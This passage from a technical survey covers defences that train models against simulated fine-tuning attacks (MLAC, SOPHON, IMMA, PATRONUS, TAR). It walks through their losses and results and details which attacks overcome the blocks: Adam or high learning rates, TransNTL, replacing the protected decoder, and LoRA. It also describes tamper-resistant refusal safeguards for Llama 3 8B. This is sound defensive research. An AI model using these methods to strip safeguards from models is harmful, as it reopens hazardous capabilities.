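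4. Update the original body to lower the desired-task loss and raise the average restricted loss.
5. Update the starting values of the attacker's head and its learning rate to lower the average restricted loss, and update the desired head to lower the desired loss.

The fourth step, with η as the outer learning rate, is

new θ = θ − η × ∇_θ (L_desired − (1/K) × Σ L_restricted(θ_k))

where θ_k is the body after k inner steps and the sum runs over all K of them. The desired-task loss prevents the defender from simply wrecking the network. Henderson and colleagues implemented the nested loops with higher, a software library built for differentiating through inner training runs.

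Training the attacker's head and learning rate makes a short simulation more demanding. If the head started from random weights, the attacker would spend its first few steps learning to use the existing features, and the defender could score well merely because the attacker ran out of steps. A well-adapted head can immediately exploit any useful features that remain. This probably lets K steps stand in for a longer attack, though Henderson and colleagues did not test the learned head separately.

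### Flipped labels and the calibration step

Raising the restricted loss is a poor way to remove information when the task has only two answers. A network that guesses gives each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A network that puts 99% on the wrong answer every time has a loss of about 4.6, so an outer loop that maximizes the loss strongly favours it. But this second network can tell the two classes apart almost perfectly, and swapping its two outputs reduces the loss to 0.01.

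Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker correct its outputs before the defender computes the loss. After each inner step, the algorithm multiplies the network's two raw output scores by a matrix W, whose entries, between −1 and 1, are chosen to make the correct labels most likely. They call this calibration. If the network has flipped the labels, W flips them back, so the loss falls and the defender gains nothing from the flip. The algorithm can also differentiate through the search for W, so that the outer loop accounts for the correction.

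The calculation also limits the loss to at most 0.69 on the batch used to fit W, because W can be all zeros, which makes the two answers equally likely. The defender can reach that limit only with outputs that no such matrix can turn into better-than-even guesses. Without the limit, the defender could easily raise the average loss over the inner steps without stopping the attacker from learning the task. Suppose the restricted loss is 20 after each of the first two steps and 0.1 after each of the other 14. The average is about 2.6, well above the 0.69 of a model that guesses throughout, even though the attacker has nearly mastered the task by the third step.

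### Blocking gender identification in biographies

The experiment used biographies from a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built for *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of gender bias in automated hiring. The dataset contains 397,340 English biographies from the public web, covering people in 28 occupations, with a binary gender label inferred from pronouns. Henderson and colleagues made profession classification the desired task and gender identification the restricted one. They treated the experiment mainly as a demonstration, but noted that a government could use a similar classifier to identify people of a certain religion or sexual orientation.

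With the original text, a randomly initialized network could learn the restricted task, identifying gender, with over 90% accuracy after ten examples, presumably from the pronouns. Pre-training therefore gave almost no advantage for the defender to remove, so Henderson and colleagues replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". Such edits leave plenty of other clues. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and gendered words such as pronouns, their occupation classifiers still tended to recognize women less reliably in occupations with fewer women. Occupation is itself a clue to gender, so a network body that is good at the desired task of predicting occupation almost certainly contains some information about gender.

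Henderson and colleagues used BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's language model BERT, to save on computing. They ran 50,000 rounds of MLAC with 16 inner steps each, or 800,000 simulated training steps in total.

Henderson and colleagues then acted as the attacker, running an automated search that made 50 fine-tuning attempts for each dataset size and used earlier results to choose the next settings. The attacker trained on a small sample but could use the entire evaluation set to pick the best settings, which real attackers short of data could not do. They repeated the search with six random seeds and different samples.

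The attacker did about as well starting from the MLAC model as from a random one at every dataset size, so the block met Henderson and colleagues' data-cost criterion. Adversarial censoring, which is equivalent to MLAC with no inner steps and no calibration, had no visible effect on the attacker's results. Henderson and colleagues also compared runs with 0, 4 and 16 inner steps. Sixteen were enough to bring the attacker's results close to those from the random model, even though the attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps. Calibration helped only modestly on average across the three step counts.

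The blocked model remained useful for classifying professions. When fine-tuned on a few examples, it did better than both ordinary BERT-tiny and a random network. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison clearly favours MLAC, because it had already trained on the profession labels. They take the result as evidence that some weights can resist one task and still adapt well to another, but leave open how to find them without training on the desired task in advance.

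### How far the result carries

The most encouraging result is the ratio of 1,000 attack steps to 16 simulated ones, which suggests that protection can last about 60 times longer than the simulation. But 1,000 was the upper limit of the search, and Henderson and colleagues tested attackers with little data, measuring only how much data an attacker needs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about long attacks with plentiful data. An attacker who trains for 1,000 steps on ten biographies sees the same text repeatedly and soon has little left to learn from it, whereas one with a large dataset gets new information from further steps.

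Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) give a general reason to doubt that such protection lasts. In *A Few Steps Further*, they class MLAC among the "look-ahead" defences, which impose some property on the model at the end of a short simulated attack, and argue that nothing enforces the property once an attacker trains past that point. They did not test MLAC, but they tested two look-ahead defences that simulate a single harmful step, along with four other defences. With all six, every model was more harmful at the end of a longer attack than at release.

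The defender in the biography experiment also had nearly ideal data. It and the attacker used different parts of the same dataset, so the test did not show whether the block would hold against biographies from another source or a reworded version of the task. Henderson and colleagues list this as a question for future work, along with larger models and more tasks. They also call for tests against stronger attackers that use adapter layers or prefix tuning, which trains a short string of artificial inputs without changing the model's weights. Adapters matter because LoRA is now widely used. The experiment also did not show whether legitimate users could fine-tune the model for other harmless tasks, because it only tested professions, the harmless task MLAC had trained on. Henderson and colleagues warn of a "risk of over-confidence" in the mechanism and describe their setting as constrained.

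BERT-tiny may also have been an easy case. Pre-training gives a model that small only a limited head start, so there is little for a block to undo.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried a version of MLAC on a much larger language model to compare it with TAR, their own method of training against simulated attacks. They negated the attacker's loss on text about hazardous subjects, but training diverged under many settings. Capping the loss at its value for a uniform guess over the vocabulary gave a usable model. The table shows this model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%. The attacks fine-tuned the model for 500 steps. The last column shows its accuracy on general knowledge before any attack.

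| Restricted subject | Before attack | After attack (average) | General knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biosecurity | 31.2% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Chemical security | 29.9% | 33.6% | 47.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 26.6% | 35.1% | 36.0% |

The block held fairly well on chemistry. The attacks recovered much of the lost accuracy on biosecurity, although a safeguard trained without simulated attacks did even worse, ending at 61.6% accuracy. General knowledge also suffered, most in the cybersecurity model, which scored 36.0%, compared with 60.7% for TAR's.

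Tamirisa and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the negated loss. When they used it in their own training procedure, even with a cap, the defender learned to raise the attacker's loss sharply over the first few inner steps, but the loss at later steps stayed low. A cap limits the reward for a confident wrong answer but does not make the answer uninformative, as calibration was meant to do in the original method. They do not mention an equivalent of calibration when describing their adapted version, and a matrix that corrects two output scores has no obvious counterpart for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The poor results are therefore stronger evidence against using the negated loss on large language models than against simulating an attacker.

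## SOPHON: non-fine-tunable learning for image models

SOPHON applies MLAC's idea of training against a simulated attacker to image classifiers and image generators. Deng and colleagues named it after an alien supercomputer built to sabotage technological progress on Earth in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. MLAC's biography experiment gave the attacker very little data. Most of SOPHON's restricted datasets have tens of thousands of images, and in a few tests the attacker kept training until accuracy stopped rising. The results therefore give some idea of how well a block holds up against an attacker with plenty of data and time to train.

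### Suppressing the attack, then repairing the model

The SOPHON objective rewards high loss on the restricted task after fine-tuning and penalizes errors in the original domain. The algorithm alternates between these two aims.

1. Draw a fine-tuning setting at random. The learning rate is one of five values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², the batch size is one of five from 50 to 250, and the simulated attacker either keeps the model's final layer or replaces it with random weights.
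2. Fine-tune a copy of the whole model on restricted images for K = 50 steps of Adam.
3. After every step, measure the copy's loss on a separate batch of restricted images.
4. Do the same for each of N draws, add up all the losses, and update the original model so that the simulated attackers would have done worse.
5. Take an ordinary training step on a batch from the original domain, to repair the damage.

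The first four steps are fine-tuning suppression, and the quantity they work on is

L_suppression = Σ_i Σ_k γ_{i,k} × L(f_{i,k})

where f_{i,k} is the copy from draw i after k steps and γ_{i,k} is a weight. As in MLAC, the sum covers the whole simulated run and not just its end.

By default, the defender ran 800 rounds on three processors, with each processor simulating one attack per round, for a total of 120,000 simulated steps. MLAC used 800,000 on a much smaller model. Deng and colleagues also saved computation by dropping second derivatives, which they acknowledge may make the algorithm less accurate.

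The random draws serve the same purpose as MLAC's learned head and learned learning rate. Replacing the final layer prevents the defender from succeeding by sabotaging only that layer and leaving good features underneath. Some of the draws produce weak simulated attacks, though. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 50 steps at 10⁻⁶ shift a weight by about 0.00005. Deng and colleagues left that rate out of their tests because it was too small for efficient training, yet about a fifth of their simulated attacks used it.

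The balance between suppression and repair depends on two further learning rates, one for each kind of update, and on how many updates of each kind the defender makes per round. The sample commands in Deng and colleagues' published code use different rates for different loss functions, so a defender will probably need to retune the balance for a new model or task.

### Why maximizing the usual loss fails

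The obvious way to suppress the attack is to maximize the loss that the attacker minimizes. Deng and colleagues show why this tends to go wrong. A classifier with C classes computes a raw score z_i for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p_i. If class 1 is the correct answer, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is

L = −log p₁ = −z₁ + log Σ exp(z_j)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is p₁ − 1 for the correct class's score and p_i for each of the others, where p_i is the probability the model assigns to class i. In ordinary training, p₁ approaches 1, every entry shrinks towards zero, and the weights stabilize. When a defender maximizes this loss instead, p₁ falls. As it drops from 0.9 to 0.01, the correct class's entry grows in size from 0.1 to 0.99. The gradient gets larger as the defender succeeds and never fades, because the loss has no maximum. Deng and colleagues plot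 five failed runs. In some, the loss stopped being a valid number, and in others it jumped abruptly and diverged.

Their first remedy is inverse cross-entropy, which the defender minimizes:

L_inverse = −log(1 − p₁)

The defender's gradient is now p₁ for the correct class and −p_i p₁ / (1 − p₁) for each of the others, so it is large while the attacker is succeeding and shrinks toward zero as the attacker fails.

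Inverse cross-entropy also helps when the defender averages the loss over the simulated run. In the earlier example, a loss of 20 after each of the first two steps hid a loss of only 0.1 after each of the other 14. Under inverse cross-entropy, the first two steps contribute almost nothing and each of the other 14 contributes about 2.35. The later steps dominate the total, so the defender can no longer score well by raising the loss only at the start of the attack.

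The other remedy for classifiers is to make the model's probabilities as even as possible, by minimizing their KL divergence from a uniform distribution:

L_uniform = −(1/C) × Σ log(C × p_i)

Here the gradient for each score is p_i − 1/C, which reaches zero when every class has the same probability.

Image generators need a different loss. Deng and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to produce pictures by removing noise. In training, the computer adds random noise ε to a picture, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy picture. The usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction ε̂ and the true noise. Its gradient with respect to the prediction is 2(ε̂ − ε), which grows without limit as the error grows, so maximizing this loss is even less stable than maximizing cross-entropy. The denial-of-service loss replaces it with the squared size of the prediction,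 ‖ε̂‖². Minimizing this loss pushes the prediction toward zero, where the gradient, 2ε̂, vanishes. A network that predicts no noise doesn't remove any, so the picture stays noisy.

All three replacements were stable. Deng and colleagues saw no instability in more than 200 optimizations with the two classifier losses, and the denial-of-service loss stayed stable over 5,000 iterations. Maximizing squared error, by contrast, produced invalid numbers in some runs and sudden drops to zero in another.

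### Blocking one labelling or all of them

Of the two classifier losses, inverse cross-entropy needs the correct label of each restricted image, so it targets one particular classification task. The uniform loss uses only the images and pushes the model towards uninformative predictions about them, whatever the task. Deng and colleagues describe a developer who wants to stop a model from identifying people's race in photographs of faces. With inverse cross-entropy and race labels, the model could still learn to identify gender from the same photographs, whereas the uniform loss should block both.

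This follows from the form of the losses, but the experiments do not test it with a second labelling of the same images. The separation may not be clean, because two tasks on the same faces rely on many of the same features, and a defence strong enough to survive retraining of the whole network may well damage them. The choice of loss also affects legitimate users. A developer who applies the uniform loss to faces also blocks harmless uses of face images, but doesn't need labels for the harmful use, and those labels may be sensitive and costly to collect.

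Inverse cross-entropy is lowest at p₁ = 0 rather than at an even guess, so it rewards confident wrong answers. MLAC's calibration step was designed to remove this weakness, and the uniform loss avoids it.

### The main test

Deng and colleagues trained CAFormer, an image classifier with 53.9 million weights, on ImageNette, a set of ten easy categories from ImageNet. The restricted task was classifying the small images in CIFAR-10 into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They ran each attack five times, fine-tuning for 20 passes through the data, or 5,000 steps. For comparison, they trained a network from scratch and fine-tuned both the original model and a model protected by the non-transferable learning of Wang and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

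| Starting model | What the attacker trains | After 1 pass | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random weights | Everything | 49.1% | 59.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| Original | Everything | 42.8% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| Original | Everything, with a new final layer | 43.1% | 79.1% | 83.4% | 85.1% |
| Original | A new final layer only | 13.5% | 28.5% | 37.3% | 44.5% |
| Non-transferable | Everything | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.4% | 84.4% |
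| Non-transferable | Everything, with a new final layer | 38.1% | 78.5% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Non-transferable | A new final layer only | 19.7% | 42.6% | 50.9% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | Everything | 10.0% | 10.5% | 13.0% | 15.2% |
| SOPHON | Everything, with a new final layer | 10.0% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| SOPHON | A new final layer only | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.4% |

Non-transferable learning gave almost no protection. When an attacker replaced the final layer and trained the whole model, accuracy was within a point of what the same training achieved on the unprotected model after five passes, and slightly higher after 20. When the attacker trained only a new final layer, accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 44.5% for the unprotected model. The method had apparently made the features more useful for the restricted task, even though the model as released scored about 10% on it. It also reduced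 accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 90.2%, whereas SOPHON reduced it to 96.2%.

The SOPHON model stayed far below one trained from scratch throughout, so by this test an attacker would be better off discarding it. However, the defender's and attacker's data may not have been fully separate. Deng and colleagues write that they gave half of each restricted training set to each side, but they also report 250 steps per pass at a batch size of 200, which corresponds to all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training images.

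### Faces, digits and other architectures

For the generator, Deng and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and made photographs of celebrities' faces the restricted domain. The random noise has a variance of one, so a network that always predicts zero should have a mean squared error of about 1. The protected model's error on faces was 0.990 at release, which suggests that the denial-of-service loss worked as intended. After 20 passes of fine-tuning, the error was still 0.705. A model trained from scratch reached 0.614 after one pass and 0.479 after 20, and the original model reached 0.457 after one. In sample pictures, the protected model could barely remove noise from faces but still handled CIFAR-100 well, where its error rose only from 0.478 to 0.500.

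However, the protected model was still improving when the test ended. Its error on faces was 0.892 after five passes, 0.750 after 15 and 0.705 after 20. Deng and colleagues do not report a longer attack on the generator, so the experiment shows that the block slows learning but not how low the error would eventually go.

They also protected CAFormer against four other datasets, two of objects and two of digits. The table shows accuracy after 20 passes.

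| Restricted dataset | From scratch | Original | SOPHON |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% |
| CINIC (objects) | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% |
| STL (objects) | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% |

Accuracy on house numbers gives a clue to how the block works. It was 19.6% after the first pass and after every later pass the paper reports, with no variation between runs. About 19.6% of the test images in that dataset show the digit 1, so a network that always answered "1" would get the same score. Accuracy on handwritten digits likewise stayed at 11.3% for most of the attack, which is also the share of ones in that test set. The fine-tuned models had apparently collapsed to a single answer, and the attacker's training did not change that.

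Results on four other classifier architectures were similar, with SOPHON models ending between 11.9% and 18.0% on CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues found that larger models kept higher accuracy in the original domain and suggest that size makes it easier to meet both goals. The evidence is weak, because the larger models mostly started with higher accuracy too, and all five models lost between 3.4 and 4.2 percentage points.

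In some of these tests, pre-training gave the attacker little lasting advantage in accuracy for SOPHON to remove. With ResNet-18, the original model, pre-trained on ImageNette, reached 71.5% after fine-tuning, while a randomly initialized one reached 72.1%. ImageNette has only 12,894 training images, about a quarter as many as CIFAR-10. A model trained on a large part of the web gives an attacker a much larger advantage, so the CAFormer test, where pre-training raised accuracy by 22 points, is more informative.

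### What happened when the attack went on

All the attacks so far used momentum, an optimizer that adds a fraction of its previous updates to the current one. This is an odd default, because the defender had simulated Adam on the grounds that it made a strong attacker. Deng and colleagues also compared five optimizers on CAFormer and CIFAR-10. With three of them, accuracy was rising late in the run, so they extended those attacks by 30 passes, to 50 in total.

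| Attacker's optimizer | From scratch, 20 passes | Original, 20 passes | SOPHON, 10 passes | SOPHON, 20 passes | SOPHON, 50 passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.2% | 10.6% | not extended |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.1% | 10.4% | not extended |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 17.6% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 10.0% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

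Fine-tuning with Adam, the optimizer the defender had trained against, eventually overcame the block. It made no progress for the first ten passes, or 2,500 steps. Accuracy then rose to 23.2% after 15 passes and 50.2% after 20, and ended well above what training from scratch achieved. The protection had lasted about 50 times as long as the 50-step simulation. That is close to the ratio of roughly 60 in the MLAC experiment, which stopped at 1,000 steps, too early to show whether the protection would later collapse.

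The difference between optimizers probably comes from how they treat small gradients. Momentum and its Nesterov variant take steps proportional to recent gradients. If the restricted loss is nearly flat around the protected weights, as the constant answers suggest, these steps are tiny and the attack stalls. Adam, Adagrad and Adadelta divide each weight's gradient by a measure of the size of its past gradients, so they can take sizeable steps even where the loss is nearly flat.

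The learning-rate tests fit this explanation. With momentum at rates up to 10⁻³, the block held for all 20 passes. At 10⁻², a hundred times the default, the SOPHON models averaged 39.2% with a standard deviation of 34.8 points. Five runs would give roughly these figures if two had reached about 80% and three had stayed at 10%. Deng and colleagues discounted this rate as too large for fine-tuning, since the original model's results were also erratic, averaging 41.9%. But an attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best result. Adagrad averaged 49.8% after 50 passes with a standard deviation of 32.4 points, which is what one would expect if three runs had reached about 76% and two had stayed at about 10%.

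At a very low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.0% at release to 1.4% after one pass and 1.0% after 20. The ten classes are equally common, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy this far below chance means the model can still tell at least some of the images apart.

Deng and colleagues also varied the batch size and found that the block held at all five values, including a batch size of 50, which gave the attacker 20,000 steps. Those tests appear to have used momentum too, so they provide little evidence about whether the block would survive as many steps of Adam.

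### Which claim survives

Deng and colleagues describe the longer attacks as a partial success. They report that the attacker gained 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points over training from scratch, but with ten times the effort: 40 to 50 passes instead of three or four. Henderson and colleagues' two measures of what an attack requires help show what the defender achieved.

The data measure compares the best accuracy from each starting point. In the optimizer comparison, this was 64.4% from scratch, 90.1% from the original model and 78.8% from the SOPHON model. Pre-training therefore gave the attacker an advantage of about 26 points before protection and about 14 afterwards. SOPHON removed a little under half of this advantage, and a successful block would have removed all of it. The comparison used a single, large dataset size, and Deng and colleagues did not test attackers with only a few examples.

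Whether fine-tuning the SOPHON model takes more compute than training from scratch depends on the accuracy the attacker needs. It does if 60% is enough, since Adam reaches that from random weights within five passes, while none of the attacks on the SOPHON model had averaged 60% after 20. An attacker who needs 75% is much better off with the released model, which can be fine-tuned to that accuracy within 50 passes. Training from scratch levelled off below 65% with every optimizer, so more compute on the same data would be unlikely to help.

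The figure of ten times the effort mixes these cases, because it compares the time the protected model takes to reach the high seventies with the time a random network takes to approach its own ceiling in the low sixties. It is more useful to compare the protected model with the unprotected one. With Adam, the original exceeded 75% in its first pass, whereas the SOPHON model needed between 20 and 50, so the block made the attack at least 20 times as long. The attack still takes little compute, since 50 passes are 12,500 steps, about a tenth of the number the defender simulated to build the block.

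The results, then, support only the claim that SOPHON delays fine-tuning on the restricted task. Deng and colleagues say that attackers "have no incentive" to use the protected model, but this is true only of attackers who rely on momentum at ordinary learning rates or who give up early.

### Attacks outside the simulation

The programme committee noted in its published review that the tests covered only some ways of adapting a model. LoRA is the most important omission. Deng and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which SOPHON remained effective when they fine-tuned CAFormer with LoRA, but they give no figures and call for a fuller evaluation. Neither the simulated nor the tested attackers reset more than the final layer, although the paper lists resetting the last few layers as a common way to begin fine-tuning. If the protected network now gives the same answer for every input,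 an attacker who knows this could look for the layers responsible and replace only those.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that four defences other than SOPHON have the same trouble with attacks that differ from those simulated.

SOPHON performed much worse in an independent test than in the original paper. Hong and colleagues benchmarked it with the classifier VGG-13, using CIFAR-10 and STL as the two domains. Before any attack, the SOPHON model scored 69.5% in the original domain, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model, and 24.8% in the restricted domain. Fine-tuning the whole network on 10% of the restricted domain's training data raised its score in that domain to 72.9%, higher than the 65.7% an ordinary model scored without any fine-tuning.

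The benchmark is a harsh test for SOPHON in two respects. Hong and colleagues gave each method at most 50 passes of training, although they note that SOPHON needs an extremely high number, so the model they attacked was poorly protected to begin with. Their two domains also have the same categories, so the defender had to preserve the ability to recognize a ship, for example, in one set of photographs and destroy it in the other. In Deng and colleagues' main test, the permitted and restricted tasks had different categories. Still, a developer with limited computing power might well end up with a model like the one in the benchmark.

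Non-transferable learning held up better in the benchmark than in Deng and colleagues' test. On the model protected by Wang and colleagues' method, the strongest attack raised accuracy in the restricted domain from 9.9% to only 37.8%. But it also cut accuracy in the original domain from 83.9% to 23.9%, so the limited gain seems to reflect general damage from fine-tuning more than selective resistance by the defence. A better-tuned attack with more data might recover more accuracy in the restricted domain, as fine-tuning did in Deng and colleagues' test.

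An attacker may not need restricted data. Hong et al., in *Your Transferability Barrier Is Fragile*, introduced an attack called TransNTL that fine-tunes a model only on images from its original domain. It exploits a side effect of non-transferable learning: models perform poorly on slightly altered versions of permitted images, much as they do on restricted ones. The attacker blurs or otherwise distorts some permitted images and trains the model to give the same answers for them as for the clean versions. This also restores accuracy on the restricted domain. In the benchmark, TransNTL used a tenth of the original training data and raised restricted accuracy to between 44.3% and 63.7% for the four non-transferable methods, and to 60.1% for SOPHON.

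Attacks with unlabelled restricted images also worked, bringing the SOPHON model to as much as 56.7%. SOPHON's simulated attackers always train on labelled images from the restricted domain, so the defender never trains against either kind of attack.

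## Simulated attackers for image generators and language models

Attacks on image generators and language models are harder to simulate than attacks on SOPHON's classifiers. A text-to-image generator consists of several networks, and users can teach it a new subject without changing any of its weights. A language model has billions of weights, so every simulated step takes a lot of computation, and it assigns probabilities to a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON to the language model Llama 3 8B. Despite heavy tuning, the resulting models scored between 23% and 27% on general-knowledge questions with four options, about the same as guessing. Methods designed for these larger models keep the nested loops but change much of the rest.

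### IMMA: making one concept hard to teach

People often adapt image generators to a particular concept, such as an artist's style or a person's face. Tools like Glaze let artists protect their pictures by adding changes too small to see, which mislead any model that trains on them. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, wanted to move this burden from the artist to whoever releases the model. They set up two nested problems:

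choose θ to maximize L(x_outer; θ, φ\*)

where φ\* is the φ that minimizes L(x_inner; θ, φ)

Here θ is the generator's weights, φ is whatever the attacker trains, and L is the generator's usual noise-prediction loss. The batches x_inner and x_outer are separate samples of images that show the restricted concept.

The contents of φ depend on the attacker's method. With Textual Inversion, φ is only the vector for a new word that stands for the concept, and the network is unchanged. With DreamBooth, which also introduces a new word, φ is the network's weights, fine-tuned on a handful of pictures. With LoRA, φ is the added low-rank matrices.

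Solving the inner problem fully in every round would take too much computation, so IMMA takes a single gradient step. It compensates by keeping φ from one round to the next, much as MLAC keeps its attacker's head, so the simulated attacker keeps improving while the defender changes the model. If the attacker trains some of the model's own weights, IMMA also copies the new values into the model before the outer update. When Zheng and Yeh left out either the carried-over φ or the copying, DreamBooth could learn the restricted concept. The outer update changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to the picture.

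The main test used versions of Stable Diffusion from which an earlier method, ESD, had erased one kind of object. An image classifier recognized the erased object in 1.3% of the pictures these models generated. Three passes of LoRA training on 20 pictures raised this to 45.5%, averaged over ten objects. With IMMA, the figure reached only 2.2%.

However, the protection also reduced accuracy on the nine other objects, from 70.6% to 49.3% on average. In the model protected against garbage trucks, it fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. The objective has no term that rewards good performance on other concepts, which probably explains much of the drop. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this loss of accuracy as a limitation.

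IMMA also made it harder to relearn eight artists' styles, and all 30 participants in a user study judged the unprotected model's pictures closer to the originals. The difference was smaller for nudity. After LoRA training on 50 explicit images, a model with nudity erased still produced 60% less detected nudity than the original Stable Diffusion, and with IMMA it produced 80% less.

In a further experiment, Zheng and Yeh tried to stop the model from learning ten specific objects, each from four to six photographs. They measured how similar the generated pictures were to the photographs, using features from the image-recognition network DINO. IMMA reduced this similarity by 36.6% on average against Textual Inversion and by 27.7% against DreamBooth with LoRA, but by only 12.0% against ordinary DreamBooth, which can change the most weights of the three. In two of the ten DreamBooth cases the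 similarity went up, but DreamBooth had failed to learn those two objects even without IMMA.

So far, each run of IMMA protects against one concept. When Zheng and Yeh ran it three times in sequence, the model resisted adaptation to all three concepts, but they warn that this may harm the model's performance on other concepts more than a single run does.

Zheng, Yang and Yeh (2024) studied classifiers that learn new categories from one or five examples each in *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes*. They ran only 200 steps of obstructive training and tested nine broad groups of ImageNet categories. Their score divides the accuracy lost on restricted classes by the accuracy lost on the others, so a selective block scores well above one. Overall, accuracy fell on the restricted classes and was largely maintained on the rest. However, the ratio can be high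 even when both losses are small. An attacker with one or five examples per class is also as short of data as the one in MLAC's biography experiment.

### PATRONUS: protecting the decoder and the denoising network

In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, a denoising network called a U-Net uses them to produce a compressed picture, and a decoder expands this into the final image. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with SOPHON, protects both the U-Net and the decoder.

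They first train the decoder to produce a blank output from compressed unsafe images and to decode everything else normally. The decoder then doubles as an output filter that a user can't simply delete. They also start from a U-Net that they have already trained to predict zero noise for unsafe images.

Li and colleagues then train each network against simulated attackers for 1,500 rounds of 20 steps. For each round, they draw an optimizer (momentum or Adam), one of four learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², and one of seven batch sizes. As in SOPHON's denial-of-service loss, the outer update pushes the attacked network's output on unsafe images toward zero. They use the first-order approximation to save memory. In every round, they also rebalance resistance and ordinary performance by choosing the weighted average of the two gradients that has the smallest length, to try to keep an update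 from improving one at the expense of the other.

To test the defence, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the U-Net on 200 captioned explicit images and gave the model sexual prompts. They scored the results with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. A black picture scored between 15 and 16. The model with nudity erased by ESD reached 32.5 after one training step, and SafeGen, another defence without simulated attacks, reached 34.2 after ten. PATRONUS stayed at about 17.5. The defence hardly affected harmless pictures. Their FID, which measures how far the distribution of generated pictures is from a reference set (lower is better), was 23.6, compared with 23.4 for the original model.

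PATRONUS began to produce occasional unsafe pictures when the attacker had more than about 2,000 images and 500 steps. Li and colleagues calculate that this is ten times the data and 25 times the computation needed to defeat the earlier defences. But 500 steps is short compared with Deng and colleagues' longest attacks on SOPHON, which took 12,500.

Other tests attacked each network separately, assuming the attacker had already bypassed the other. This is realistic for Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download the original decoder and replace the protected one with it. In an attack using Adam, the protected decoder's error on unsafe images fell from 0.409 to 0.032 after 40 steps and 0.019 after 50. The error was still falling when the reported results ended at 50 steps, but it remained above the original decoder's error of about 0.003.

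The U-Net resisted LoRA better than full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues gave the attacker 3,000 captioned images. LoRA left the loss above 1.0 at every rank from 8 to 256, while full fine-tuning with Adam or a similar optimizer brought it close to the original model's. They report that the network still could not produce unsafe pictures at that loss.

### TAR: simulated attacks on a language model

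Tamirisa and colleagues applied tampering attack resistance (TAR) to two kinds of safeguard in Llama 3 8B, one that suppresses hazardous knowledge and one that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

For hazardous knowledge, TAR first installs a safeguard that need not resist fine-tuning. This step, called random mapping, assigns every token a fixed random vector and trains the model on hazardous text so that its hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, line up with these random vectors. A standard language-modelling loss on harmless text preserves the model's other abilities.

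After this step, the model scores near chance on questions about biosecurity, but fine-tuning easily brings the knowledge back. The second stage therefore trains against simulated attacks, for 750 rounds:

1. Pick a simulated attack at random. For biosecurity, there are six, which combine three choices of training text with two learning rates.
2. Fine-tune every weight of a copy of the model for 64 steps.
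3. At intervals during the run, for example every fourth step, measure the tamper-resistance loss on a held-out batch and add its gradient to a running total.
4. Update the original model with this total and the gradient of a loss on harmless text.

Measuring the loss at several points in one run substitutes for simulating separate attacks of different lengths and takes less compute. TAR uses the first-order approximation, so it can compute the gradient at each point and discard the intermediate results.

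The defender minimizes

λ_TR × L_TR(θ′) + L_LM(θ) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where θ′ is the attacked weights, θ is the weights the defender will release, and λ_TR sets how much resistance counts. L_LM is the usual next-token loss on harmless text x. The last term is the squared distance between the model's hidden states on that text and the hidden states it had before the second stage. It helps keep the network's internal processing of harmless text intact as well as its answers.

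L_TR differs between the two safeguards. For hazardous knowledge, it is the negative of the entropy of the model's predictions:

L_TR = −H, where H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and p_i is the probability of token i. Entropy is highest, at about 11.76, when all tokens are equally likely. Maximizing it therefore avoids both weaknesses of the negated loss, which rewards confident wrong answers and very high loss early in the attack. During training, entropy eventually reached this maximum at every simulated step.

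For refusals, the simulated attacker trains on harmful answers, and L_TR is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers:

L_TR = −log σ(β × [log(p(refusal)/p₀(refusal)) − log(p(harmful)/p₀(harmful))])

Here p is the probability the attacked model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gives to it, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss is small if the attacked model still favours the refusal over the harmful answer. This can be true even as the model keeps getting better at harmful answers, so the preference loss is a weaker requirement than maximum entropy.

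### How well TAR held up

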